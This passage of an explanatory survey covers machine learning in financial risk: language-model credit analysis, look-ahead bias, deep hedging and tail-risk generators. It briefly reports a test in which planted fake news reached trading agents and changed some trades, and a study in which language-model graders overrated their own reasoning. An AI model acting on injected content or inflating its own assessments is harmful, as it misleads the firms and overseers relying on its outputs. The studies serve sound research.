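Other researchers compare models with professional credit ratings. *CreditARF* (2025) reports that neural networks predicted ratings better when they used features that language models had extracted from annual reports as well as financial ratios. *CreditXAI* (2025) uses several cooperating copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, since superseded, to rate US companies, and checks the results against the major agencies' ratings for 5,403 company-years. Both papers test whether models can match the agencies' ratings, which is different from predicting which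 companies will fail.

*Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a list of distress-related terms against actual bankruptcies. The method uses no language model, so it is a useful minimum standard for those that do. Adding it to five accounting measures raised the AUC from 0.832 to 0.902. The share of test bankruptcies among the tenth of companies rated riskiest rose from 44% to 65%. These percentages rest on few cases, since the whole sample had only 128 bankruptcies among 40,475 annual reports.

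### Invented and stale facts

Boustanifar and Mansouri asked each model to divide the number of specific details in a call by the number of words, and the models invented the word totals. These ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. Replacing them with the true totals raised the average correlation from 0.23 to 0.47. A bank runs the same risk if it lets a language model calculate the pump maker's debt ratio directly, and it can remove that risk by having the model pass the numbers to ordinary code.

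Some errors are missing steps in an argument. *Evidence-Supported Credit Risk Report Generation Using News-Centric Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a report that moved straight from falling profits to a higher risk that the borrower could not refinance its debt, a conclusion that also needs other conditions, such as rising debt and tighter credit. Financial experts reported substantially fewer hallucinations when reports linked each conclusion to news and a database of facts about companies, but they gave qualitative feedback and did not count errors.

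A fact that was once correct can also be out of date. The pump maker might have repaid $20 million since its last annual report, in which case a forward contract for $25 million would be far too large. The model's knowledge may also end earlier than a bank expects. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) found that models' knowledge stopped up to eight months before the date their developers gave.

News searches can also return false stories. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers fed invented news to trading agents. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 27% changed the trade.

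### Foresight that is really memory

Suppose the bank tests its system on the pump maker's 2019 annual report, and the model rates a supplier stoppage as very likely. Factories did close in 2020, but the model was trained on text written after that, so its rating may come from data about the pandemic rather than from the report. This is called look-ahead bias. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which a model given earnings calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk. Telling the model to ignore later events did not help.

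Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test for memory by giving the model no information it could use to reason about a forecast. They provide only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the combined probability of "up" and "down" measures its confidence that it remembers the move.

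Kodak's shares traded up about 318% on 29 July 2020, after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only the company's name and the date, Llama-3.3-70B put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". A backtest that showed the model the Kodak headline and asked for a forecast would have counted a correct answer as forecasting skill, even though the model could give that answer without the headline.

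The model's forecasts from headlines worked better where its memory was stronger. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in the memory measure strengthened the link between forecast and next-day return by about a third. The effect disappeared for 2024, after the model's training data ended. Llama-3.3-70B is an old model now, but the test works on any model whose answer probabilities are available.

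In Jia's test, which doesn't need those probabilities, a model forecasts markets from monthly snapshots of US economic data, exactly as published at the time. Some versions include the date, others omit it, and others give a date that is wrong by five and a half years. If the forecasts came only from the data, the date would make no difference. All six 2026 models gave more pessimistic forecasts for crisis months when the date was included, and the pessimism also followed the false dates. None of the three 2024 models with usable results showed this pattern, so newer models seem to be worse in this respect.

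*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) describes a test closer to the pump maker's problem. It compares the currency forecasts of GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 for a period that only GPT-4o's training covered. It also builds a portfolio purely from past currency returns the model had memorized, as a benchmark for the model's forecasts.

Hiding names and dates only partly solves the problem, because models can work them out from small clues. Other researchers have trained a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. Ren and colleagues report that trading strategies based on two ordinary models had Sharpe ratios of 1.53 and 1.76, while a strategy based on one of these date-limited models had a ratio of 0.95. So more than half of the apparent skill may be genuine. The rest may come from memory, or the date-limited model may just be weaker.

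The cleanest test uses only events that happened after the model's training ended, but this leaves very little data. The sample in Zhang, Lin et al. averaged about 11 bankruptcies a year, so a one-year test on similar companies would include too few to measure much.

Look-ahead bias matters less when a model only describes a text. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that the link between sentiment scores and share-price reactions did not weaken after a model's training data ended.

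### What a bank can check before the event

A bank can check much of a recommendation in advance. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) gives a checklist for whether a credit analysis covers the right borrower and loan, dates its sources, labels its estimates clearly and uses consistent numbers. For the pump maker, code can confirm that each quotation appears in the report, recalculate the €2.3 million, compare the size of the hedge with the remaining debt and test the proposal against the bank's lending limits. A person still has to decide whether the quotations support the conclusion, as the Best Buy case shows.

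Using another language model for that last check is risky. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) had five models grade the reasoning in their own and one another's assessments of merchants' risk. In 23 of 25 pairings, the grading model gave higher marks than the average of 26 payment-industry experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, both since superseded, overrated their own reasoning by more than twice the average margin. The *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) has so far relied entirely on model judges.

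No check can confirm in advance that the foundry has, for example, a 10% chance of stopping this year, and a single outcome won't settle it either. If the bank rated 100 suppliers at 10%, about ten should stop within the year, give or take three, so 20 stoppages would be good evidence that the ratings were too low. This assumes that suppliers fail independently, which they don't in a recession.

A loss on a hedge also doesn't prove that the advice was bad. If the euro rises to $1.20, a company that agreed to buy $25 million at $1.10 per euro pays €1.9 million more than it would have unhedged. The hedge protected the company against a fall in the euro that didn't happen.

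Some designs limit the harm from a wrong judgement by keeping the model away from the decision. In Dixon (2026), *Belief at Risk*, the language model only estimates the probability of each market regime, such as calm or crisis, and a formula combines its answer with a prior estimate:

new probability ∝ (model's probability)^η × prior probability

The exponent η, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the model gets. Suppose the prior chance of a crisis is 5% and the model outputs 90%. With η = 1, the new estimate is 32%, and with η = 0.5 it is 14%. Lowering η dampens overconfident answers and correct warnings equally.

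### Does the advice improve outcomes?

There is little evidence, and the best of it concerns households. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Participants divided a hypothetical balance among 11 products, saw either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o, and could then change their choice. Both models are now well out of date.

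About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. People who saw the aggressive advice took more risk, but the two groups' Sharpe ratios did not differ detectably. Everyone received advice, so the comparison between groups cannot show whether advice was better than none.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had about 1,000 Americans write requests for advice, and simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's answers throughout their lives. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30 and invested mostly in diversified funds, which is closer to standard economic theory than people's actual behavior is. But the model also recommended sharp cuts in spending after a job loss, even for people with enough savings to avoid them. It recommended investing more in shares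 when an otherwise identical request came from a man. Results with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra were similar.

These are simulated outcomes for people who follow the advice completely. In the Korean experiment, those who changed their portfolios moved only about halfway towards the recommendation.

Research on companies' annual reports and credit ratings measures the accuracy of labels and scores, but not whether a model's suggested hedge or second supplier reduced a firm's losses. Wang also did not measure whether the system saved analysts time. A bank could test model-drafted remedies by giving them to a random half of its loan officers and comparing losses, but defaults are so rare that it would probably need years to see a difference.

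## How does a model learn which hedge or position cut to recommend?

A model can recommend a hedge or a position cut by searching for the action with the smallest estimated tail loss. An ordinary optimizer can make a one-off choice, such as how much money to move from shares to bonds, directly from a list of scenarios. If a bank has to adjust a hedge every day, a neural network can learn a trading rule from simulated markets. Learned hedges have beaten the textbook method in simulations where trading is expensive, but their results on real prices are mixed. Errors in the scenarios do more harm here than in a forecast, because the search tends to pick the action whose risk the scenarios understate most.

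### Choosing the mix with the lowest expected shortfall

Suppose a fund holds $80 million in shares and $20 million in bonds, and wants the split with the lowest ES. Its model gives ten equally likely scenarios for the next month. To keep the arithmetic short, ES here is the average loss in the two worst scenarios, or the worst 20% of cases. The table shows losses in millions of dollars, with gains as negative numbers.

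| Scenario | $100 million in shares | $100 million in bonds | Current mix (80/20) | Lowest-ES mix (40/60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share crash | 10 | −2 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| Smaller fall in shares | 6 | −1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Jump in interest rates | 2 | 5 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Inflation scare | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Each of six quiet scenarios | −5 | −1.5 | −4.3 | −2.9 |
| ES | 8.0 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 3.3 |

The recommendation is to sell $40 million of shares and buy bonds. The first $20 million cuts ES by $1.9 million, and the second by only $0.9 million, because by then the jump in interest rates is one of the two worst scenarios. The fund's average monthly gain falls from $0.94 million to $0.62 million, so firms usually add a minimum expected return to the problem.

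The two worst scenarios change with the mix, which makes a direct search clumsy. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, solved this with a formula that needs no ranking of scenarios. It has the same form as the bracket in the FZ0 penalty, with a trial value c in place of the VaR forecast. For a loss L and a confidence level a (80% here), it is:

c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − a)

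E is the average over all scenarios. For the 40/60 mix with c = 2, three losses exceed c, by 1.8, 0.8 and 0.8, so the average excess over the ten scenarios is 0.34. Dividing by 0.2 gives 1.7, and adding c gives a total of 3.7. With c = 2.8, only one loss exceeds c, by 1.0, and the total is 2.8 + 0.5 = 3.3. With c = 3.8, no loss exceeds c, so the total is 3.8. The lowest total, 3.3, is the ES, and the c that produces it, 2.8, is the VaR.

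An optimizer can therefore find the VaR and the lowest ES in one step by varying c and the portfolio weights together. Each scenario's excess is either zero or a linear function of the weights and c, so the problem often becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve for portfolios with many holdings.

### How optimization magnifies errors

Suppose the fund's scenarios come from a decade in which bonds never fell, so the model assigns bonds zero loss in the interest-rate and inflation scenarios. The optimizer then moves all the money into bonds and reports an ES of zero. If the bond losses in the table can happen, the true ES is $4.5 million, above the $3.3 million of the 40/60 mix.

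The same error would have done less harm to a fund that held the 40/60 mix for other reasons. Its model would have reported an ES of $2.3 million instead of $3.3 million, an error of $1.0 million. Optimization increased the error to $4.5 million by moving money into the asset whose risk the model understated.

Random errors have a similar effect. Say a fund compares 100 mixes that all have a true ES of $3 million, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of $0.5 million. The lowest of the 100 estimates will average about $1.75 million, but the true ES of that mix is still $3 million. Re-estimating its ES on scenarios that the optimizer did not use would expose this error, but not the missing bond losses if the new scenarios came from the same decade. A cap on each position limits the damage in both cases.

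### The textbook hedge

The hedge for an option has to change over time. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a bank sells three-month calls on one million shares when both the share price and the fixed price are $100. If volatility is 20% a year and the interest rate is zero, the standard Black-Scholes formula values each call at about $4.

The option's delta is the change in its value when the share price rises by $1, which is about $0.52 here. The bank therefore buys 520,000 shares, so that if the share price rises slightly, the gain on the shares offsets the loss on the options. When the share price rises to $101, delta becomes about $0.56 and the bank has to buy another 40,000 shares.

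In theory, a bank can remove all the risk by continuously adjusting its shares, if trading is free and volatility stays constant. In practice, each trade costs money and volatility can change. If volatility jumps from 20% to 30% while the share price stays at $100, the options become about $2 million more expensive and the shares gain nothing. Traders offset this exposure to volatility, called vega, by buying other options, which cost far more to trade than shares.

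### Deep hedging

Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, replaced the formula with a neural network that learns when and how much to trade. Training repeats the following steps:

1. A simulator generates a batch of possible price paths (256 in the original experiments).
2. On each trading date, the network receives market data, such as prices and volatility, together with its current holdings, and outputs its new holdings.
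3. At the end of each path, the program calculates the final loss, which is the option payout plus trading costs, minus the premium received and the gains on the hedge.
4. The program calculates a risk measure, such as ES, over the batch, and adjusts the network's parameters to lower it.

For ES, step 4 uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with c as one more parameter to train. Training doesn't require the right trade for each day, because the final loss depends on every trade along the path and the software can calculate each trade's effect on it. Current holdings are an input because, when trading costs money, the best trade depends on what the bank already owns.

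Buehler and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated market without trading costs, where theory gives a nearly perfect hedge. The network could trade a $100 share and an instrument linked to volatility. When they trained it to minimize the average loss over the worst half of outcomes, it closely matched the theoretical hedge, and the seller of a 30-day call had to charge $1.94 to bring that average to zero. When they trained it to minimize the average loss over the worst 1%, its extreme losses were smaller but its typical hedging error was larger, and the required price rose to $3.49.

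A network can also exploit errors in its simulator. Buehler and colleagues point out that selling options makes money on average in most market scenarios, despite occasional drastic losses. If the risk measure gives those losses too little weight, or the simulator makes them too rare, the best strategy may be to sell as many options as possible. Limits on holdings help, as does a simulator in which no trade makes money on average. *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, that judging hedges by cost can favor a rule that hardly hedges and leaves the bank with large risks.

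### Gains when trading is expensive

In *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026) trained a network to hedge a 60-day call with both the share and a 120-day call. They compared it with a delta hedge and with a delta-vega hedge, which trades the same two instruments by formula. The table gives each hedge's average loss plus the variance of its result over 10,000 simulated paths, in per cent of the starting share price, so lower is better.

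| Cost of trading shares / options | Delta hedge | Delta-vega hedge | Learned hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% / 1% | 3.00 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 0.01% / 5% | 3.00 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| 0.05% / 5% | 3.41 | 1.07 | 0.56 |

At the lowest trading costs, the delta-vega formula did slightly better than the learned hedge. At the highest costs, the learned hedge lost 0.35% on average and the delta-vega hedge lost 0.84%, with a similar spread of results. The learned hedge lost less because the network traded the option only about half as much. But the delta-vega formula ignores trading costs, so it becomes an easier benchmark to beat as costs rise.

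Colombi and colleagues used networks trained only on simulated data to hedge real S&P 500 options from 2019 to 2022. The learned hedge and the delta-vega hedge, which both used a second option, each had about half the delta hedge's spread of profits and losses. The learned hedge had a narrower spread than the delta-vega hedge at similar cost, mainly in volatile periods. Most of the improvement over the delta hedge therefore came from adding the second option, which doesn't require a learned model.

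### A harder benchmark on real prices

A simple rule can account for trading costs when a bank hedges with the underlying asset alone. Under the Whalley-Wilmott rule, the bank trades only when its holding leaves a band around delta, and then only back to the band's edge. The band's width grows with the cube root of the trading cost, so doubling the cost makes the band 26% wider.

*Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* (Kumar, 2026) compared this rule with three learned hedges on real Bitcoin options. In each test, the seller of one option could trade Bitcoin every hour for up to 24 hours.

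| Hedge | Average result | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | Average number of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | −$39 | $885 | 20.4 |
| Delta with a no-trade band | −$30 | $864 | 2.5 |
| Three learned hedges | −$47 to −$51 | $966 to $995 | 20.4 |

The learned hedges traded about as often as the delta hedge, even when Kumar increased the training penalty for trading twentyfold. Kumar suggests this happened because the networks had only 8,922 training examples, whereas simulations often supply 100,000 or more, and because the networks had no built-in way to decide not to trade. *No-Transaction Band Network* (2021) addresses the second problem by building a no-trade band into the network, which then trained faster and hedged better than an ordinary one.

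The 11,546 tests came from only 16 separate days, during a period when Bitcoin's price rose strongly. The learned hedges did worse than the no-trade band by a statistically significant margin. They also did worse than plain delta, but that difference could be due to chance. *Deep kernel hedging* (2026), which also tested on real prices, found that learned hedges performed well but urged caution because the test sample was small.

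### When the market stops matching the training data

A learned hedge can depend on a market relationship that later weakens. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) trained networks on past S&P 500 options and tested them on each year from 2015 to 2023. The networks hedged a purchased call with a short position in the index, which gains when the index falls. They usually sold less of the index than delta hedging requires. When the index falls, the volatility implied by option prices usually rises, which supports the value of the call, so a smaller hedge is enough.

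The learned hedge significantly reduced the variance of losses in seven of the nine years, typically by about a third. But in 2022 the index fell by 20%, and rising volatility did little to support the calls' prices. On the 55% of days when both the index and the call fell, the learned hedge recovered 92% of the average loss on the call, compared with about 101% for the delta hedge. The learned hedge also did significantly worse that year on the measure it had been trained to improve, which penalized daily losses. These tests assumed no trading costs.

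A similar weakness appears in simulations. In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) slightly altered simulated price paths, choosing the changes that hurt a trained network most. The hedging loss rose from 1.93 to about 2.45, even though the changes barely affected the paths' overall variances and correlations. Random errors in a simulator would probably do less harm than changes chosen this way.

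A more realistic simulator does not necessarily produce a better hedge. Hashimoto, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism*, proved that a simulator can match every statistic used to check it and still give the wrong risk for a hedge. The simulator needs to measure accurately the risk of each hedge the network could choose. Suppose hedge A has a true ES of $3.0 million and hedge B $3.8 million, and the simulator is wrong by up to $0.5 million for each. It might show $3.5 million for A and $3.3 million for B, so training would select B and the bank would bear $0.8 million more risk. In general, the extra risk is at most twice the simulator's largest error, plus any extra risk from imperfect training. In tests on real prices, the best simulator depended on the type of hedging network and the option.

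### Training against many possible markets, and what it costs

One remedy is to train on a range of simulators. In one version that He and colleagues tested, the developer estimates the simulator's parameters on 26 different periods and draws new values between the lowest and highest estimates. Another remedy is adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the small changes to the paths that hurt the current network's performance most, then trains it on both the original and the changed paths.

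Adversarial training helps most when data are scarce. With 5,000 simulated paths, it cut the average hedging loss from 6.21 to 2.86, but with 100,000 paths it made almost no difference. He and colleagues tested hedges for options on five US shares, using real prices from 9 March 2020, as markets crashed. They rescaled each share's price to start at 10. For Microsoft, a network trained on a single simulator lost 4.34. Adversarial training cut the loss to 0.56, training on a range of simulators cut it to 0.22, and combining the two cut it to 0.14. Each method alone reduced the loss for all five shares, but adding adversarial training to the range of simulators reduced it further for only three. These results cover one price path per company, so they are weak evidence about crashes in general.

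In the fund example, a manager who is unsure whether bonds can lose money and wants the smallest ES in the worse of the two cases would choose the 40/60 mix. If bonds turn out to be safe, the fund has an ES of $2.3 million instead of zero. If they are not, the mix lowers ES by $1.2 million, from $4.5 million to $3.3 million. This protection is therefore worthwhile only if the manager gives the second case enough weight.

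In published tests, adversarial training has worsened average results only slightly. Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, combined it with extra weight on the paths with the worst losses and tested it in a simulated market whose average return and volatility drifted steadily. In the period furthest from the training data, expected shortfall fell by 19%, while the average result worsened by only about 1%. They then simulated paths from models fitted to share prices from 2024 and 2025, when falls were milder than in the training years. The method lowered risk in six of ten cases, left it unchanged in three and raised it in one.

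These studies used separate validation data to choose the adversary's strength, which keeps the cost down but assumes that the validation period resembles the future. Conventional models show a similar trade-off. *Hedging market risk and uncertainty via a robust portfolio approach* (2026) found that cautious hedge ratios beat standard ones in the worst cases, but not always.

### Evidence of use by banks

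Hans Buehler and Ben Wood, who wrote the 2018 deep hedging paper with two others, worked at J.P. Morgan, though the paper says its opinions do not necessarily reflect the bank's. Nomura Asset Management is one of the institutions behind *No-Transaction Band Network*. He et al. write that the industry has widely adopted deep hedging, but they cite no source. These papers show that financial firms took part in the research, but not how much money they hedge this way.

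### Hedges that cannot be traded at the assumed price

A recommended hedge or sale reduces risk only if the firm can carry it out at roughly the price the model assumed. Suppose a model recommends selling $20 million of corporate bonds. In normal markets, the sale might cost 0.1%, or $20,000. In a crisis, it might cost 2%, or $400,000, and the firm might find buyers for only $2 million a day, especially if other firms are selling the same bonds.

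The fund then keeps part of the position for nine more days. If the bonds' daily volatility is 1%, the 99% VaR over that time is about $0.8 million, assuming independent and normally distributed price changes. If the crisis has raised volatility to 3%, the VaR is about $2.4 million. A model that assumed an immediate sale would leave out this risk.

Experiments on learned hedges mostly leave out the rise in trading costs during a crisis. Zernikov used prices halfway between the buying and selling quotes. Kumar charged the same 0.05% for buying and later selling Bitcoin in every market. Kumar also dropped the 27% of hourly option quotes that lacked a buyer or a seller. The hedges traded only Bitcoin, so this didn't affect their trading costs, but it excluded the options that were hardest to trade. In Colombi and colleagues' simulations, raising the cost of trading options from 1% to 5% increased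 the delta-vega hedge's average loss from 0.17% to 0.70% of the share price. They trained a new network for each cost level, whereas a bank would enter a crisis with a network trained on earlier costs.

In the S&P 500 test, the learned hedge also held more of the second option than the delta-vega hedge did. It therefore depended more on the options market in volatile periods, when it had its advantage and options are often most expensive to trade.

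Deep hedging can represent some of these problems because Buehler and colleagues' method lets trading costs and limits vary with market conditions. A bank could train the network on some paths where costs rise tenfold or trading stops for a week, and the network might then learn to buy protection earlier. The bank would still have to decide how often such paths occur and how bad they get, with few past crises to base its estimates on.

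## Why are rare, large losses so hard to learn, and can simulated crises help?

Large losses are hard to learn because so few of them are on record. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, estimates losses beyond the record by assuming a shape for the tail of the loss distribution. Far out in the tail, that assumption affects the estimates more than the choice of model does. Generative models can produce any number of artificial crises, but so far the best of them have estimated tail risk only about as accurately as simply replaying past data. There is also little evidence that training on artificial crises improves forecasts.

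### Counting the evidence

A 99% VaR estimated from 250 days of history depends on two or three losses, and a 97.5% ES on about six. Even if daily changes follow a normal distribution, an ES averaged from six losses has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 9%. Heavier tails make the error much larger.

Ten-day losses, which bank capital rules use, are even scarcer. A bank can form 250 overlapping ten-day returns from little more than a year of prices, but they cover only about 25 separate ten-day periods, and a single crash day appears in ten of the 250 returns. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (2026) notes that researchers have paid far less attention to whether a reserve estimated this way covers later losses.

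Recording prices more often gives a model more data but no more crises to learn from. Prices recorded every few seconds yield thousands of 15-minute returns a month, but they all come from the same market conditions.

Danielsson (2024), in *AI and Systemic Risk*, puts the frequency of crises at one in 43 years. If crises arrive independently at that rate, a ten-year training set has about a 21% chance of containing one. Danielsson also writes that crises share common fundamentals but each is unique in its details, so a model trained on one crisis may learn little about the next.

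### Extending the record with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample behave. According to its Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, losses beyond a high threshold follow nearly the same family of shapes for a broad class of distributions, whatever those distributions look like in the middle. The family is the generalized Pareto distribution. As Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021) write it in *Pareto GAN*, the chance that a loss beyond the threshold exceeds it by more than y is:

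(1 + ξ · y / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ sets how slowly the chance falls as y grows. The normal distribution has ξ = 0, where the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is above zero, the tail follows a power law with tail index 1/ξ. (Huster and colleagues call ξ itself the tail index.) Far out in the tail, a loss twice as large is 16 times rarer if the tail index is 4, and 8 times rarer if it is 3.

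Suppose a portfolio loses more than 3% on one day in 100. The table extends that figure under three assumptions. The last two columns assume that losses beyond 3% follow a pure power law.

| | Normal | Tail index 4 | Tail index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss exceeded on 1 day in 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Average loss on the worst 1% of days | 3.4% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Loss exceeded on 1 day in 2,500 (ten years) | 4.3% | 6.7% | 8.8% |
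| Time between daily losses above 6% | 2,400 years | 6.4 years | 3.2 years |

All three columns have the same 99% VaR, so no count of exceptions at that level can tell them apart, however long the backtest.

To choose a column, a bank has to estimate the tail index from its own worst losses. The usual method, Hill's estimator, divides each of these losses by the threshold, averages the logarithms of the ratios, and takes the reciprocal. An average of 0.25 gives a tail index of 4. If the bank has 1,000 days of data and uses the worst 2.5%, it averages over 25 losses, and the standard error of the index is about 4 / √25 = 0.8. A bank whose true index is 4 could therefore easily get an estimate of 3.

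By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing an exponent of 3 from one of 4 takes about 85 such losses, or nearly 14 years of data. It takes longer in practice because bad days cluster. Lowering the threshold would give the bank more observations, but it would also include fairly ordinary days, which don't follow the power law.

The same uncertainty affects the ES estimated from six losses. The estimate's standard error is about 17% if the tail index is 4 and 27% if it is 3, roughly two and three times the standard error for normally distributed losses.

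### What trees and networks do beyond their data

Tree models cannot forecast a loss larger than those in their training data. Their forecast also stops changing once an input passes the highest value seen in training. If the VIX never went above 40 in training, the forecast is the same at 41 as at 80.

The forecast of a common ReLU neural network consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, so it continues in a straight line beyond the last kink. That line can rise without limit, but its slope comes from the few training days near the edge of the data. In slides, Danielsson makes the general point that AI can be bad at extrapolating when it lacks a causal model.

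Networks that generate scenarios have a more specific limit. They transform random noise, usually normally distributed, into market moves. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2019) proves that a function with a bounded slope (a Lipschitz function) cannot turn light-tailed noise into a heavy-tailed output. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast. *Copula & Marginal Flows* (2019) similarly shows that a network's output cannot have heavier tails than its noise. Huster and colleagues give an exact result for ReLU networks with normal noise, whose tails keep the normal shape if the output is unbounded.

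Suppose a network has one standard normal noise input, gives a loss of zero when the noise is zero, and changes its output by at most 2 percentage points per unit of noise. A 10% loss then needs noise of at least 5 in absolute value, which happens at most once in about 1.7 million draws. A 20% loss needs noise of at least 10, which is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times rarer. Under a power law with tail index 4, a 20% loss would be only 16 times rarer than a 10% loss.

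A larger network can have a steeper slope, and it can approximate a power law within the range of its data. Huster and colleagues observe that such generators fit the training data closely and interpolate well but do not extrapolate reasonably. Bounded noise is worse because it gives bounded output. When Huster and colleagues trained a generator with uniform noise on very heavy-tailed data, every sample lay between −15 and 15.

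The limit covers most standard designs. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) applies it to ordinary normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn noise into data. *Learning to Simulate from Heavy-Tailed Distribution via Diffusion Model* shows in theory that existing diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, have trouble with the tail in both training and generation.

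### Attaching a heavier tail

One fix is to start from heavier-tailed noise. Pareto GAN draws a uniform random number U between 0 and 1 and uses (U^(−ξ) − 1) / ξ as its noise. With ξ = 0.25, one draw in 10,000 exceeds 36, compared with 3.7 for standard normal noise. Huster and colleagues prove that a ReLU network passes this tail on to its output, provided the output is unbounded. The method can also give each output its own tail index, which a portfolio needs because some assets have heavier tails than others.

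The Pareto GAN paper compares its generator with three others on typing intervals, Wikipedia page views, links in a social network, and daily price changes of S&P 500 stocks from 1999 to 2013. Pareto GAN matched the tail best on all four datasets. On Wikipedia page views, its tail error was 4.5, against 8.6 for the best alternative. The models trained on less than 10% of each dataset, and the test data included more extreme values than the training data, so the results show that the method extends a tail well. But the data were split at random, so days from the 2008 crash could appear in both the training and test data for stocks, and the results don't show that the method can anticipate a crash.

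The method still needs a value for ξ, which is hard to estimate from only 25 losses. *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026) criticizes Pareto GAN because its performance can depend on an accurate estimate of the tail index.

A bank can also attach a power-law tail to a forecasting network. The network forecasts the 95% VaR, which is easier to learn because losses exceed it on 5% of days, and the power law extrapolates from there to rarer losses. With a tail index of 4, the 99.9% VaR is 50^(1/4), or 2.66, times the 95% VaR. If the network forecasts a 95% VaR of 1% for a calm day and 2% for a turbulent one, the 99.9% VaRs are 2.7% and 5.3%. With a tail index of 3, the turbulent day's 99.9% VaR would be 7.4%.

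In the IMF working paper *Forecasting Tail Risk via Neural Networks with Asymptotic Expansions*, Sakurai and Chen (2024) tested another hybrid that uses no extreme value theory. An LSTM forecasts the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of returns, and the standard Cornish-Fisher formula converts them into a 97.5% VaR. With no skewness and an excess kurtosis of 3, the formula raises the VaR from 1.96 to about 2.17 standard deviations.

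They tested the hybrid on 30 assets in four periods, before and during the 2008 crisis and before and during the pandemic. It beat a model based on extreme value theory on every measure in all but one case. However, the 97.5% level used in that comparison puts extreme value theory at a disadvantage, because its main advantage is in estimating much rarer losses. The hybrid's number of exceptions was usually closer to the expected number than that of EGARCH, a variant of GARCH, but the hybrid did worse on a measure that also counts the size of exceptions. In both calm and crisis periods, it generally did worse than CAViaR, an econometric model that forecasts VaR directly from its own past values and recent returns.

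The design also has a theoretical weakness. If the tail index is 4 or lower, the true kurtosis is infinite, so the sample kurtosis doesn't converge to a stable value as more data is added, and one extreme day can change it greatly.

### How a model generates crises

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. A generator turns noise into price paths, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish these paths from real ones. The widely used Wasserstein version measures how far probability must move to turn the generated distribution into the real one.

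Errors in the tail barely change that distance. Suppose a generator is perfect except that, on 0.5% of days, it gives a loss of 3% when the real loss is 13%. The distance is 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 percentage points, the same as if every return were off by 0.05 points. But the generator understates the average loss on the worst 1% of days by 5 percentage points.

*Tail-GAN*, published in *Management Science*, changes the penalty. It runs a set of trading strategies on the real and generated prices, and trains the generator with a joint VaR and ES score like FZ0 so that each strategy's VaR and ES match on both. Some strategies hold a fixed position and others trade over time. The profit on a buy-and-hold position depends only on the total price change, so the set also needs strategies whose profit depends on the order of the moves, such as one that buys after falls.

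The training covers only the chosen strategies, so a fund that changes its positions might move outside them. GAR's adversary instead looks for the strategy whose risk the current generator misstates most, and training then corrects that error. GAR is also conditional, meaning its scenarios depend on present market conditions. This suits a risk manager, since an unconditional generator gives the same scenarios on a quiet day as in a panic. But conditioning divides the data, leaving very few examples of the worst conditions.

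Diffusion models can also generate sequences of returns that match a chosen condition, such as the crash intensity the user sets in *Diffusion-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Portfolio Optimization under Stress Scenarios* (2025).

### Do the generated tails match later losses?

Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran one of the cleaner comparisons in *Diachronic Sample Integration*. They trained generators on share prices of four large US companies and a Nasdaq-100 fund, recorded every nine seconds in November 2019, and tested them on the first week of December. The generators produced 1,000 15-minute paths. The table gives the average error in the 5% VaR and ES of 65 trading strategies, first for an artificial market whose behaviour does not change, then for the real prices.

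| Method | Error, artificial market | Error, real prices |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| Tail-GAN | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion model | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Diffusion model, samples pooled | 3.7% | 10.6% |
| Wasserstein GAN | 17.3% | 29.9% |

No generator clearly beat historical simulation, which reused the November data without training a model. The pooled diffusion model's lead on real prices is smaller than the variation between training runs. The market's change between November and December probably caused much of the 11% error, since historical simulation did far better when the process stayed the same. The period was calm, and the 5% level is a mild test of the tail.

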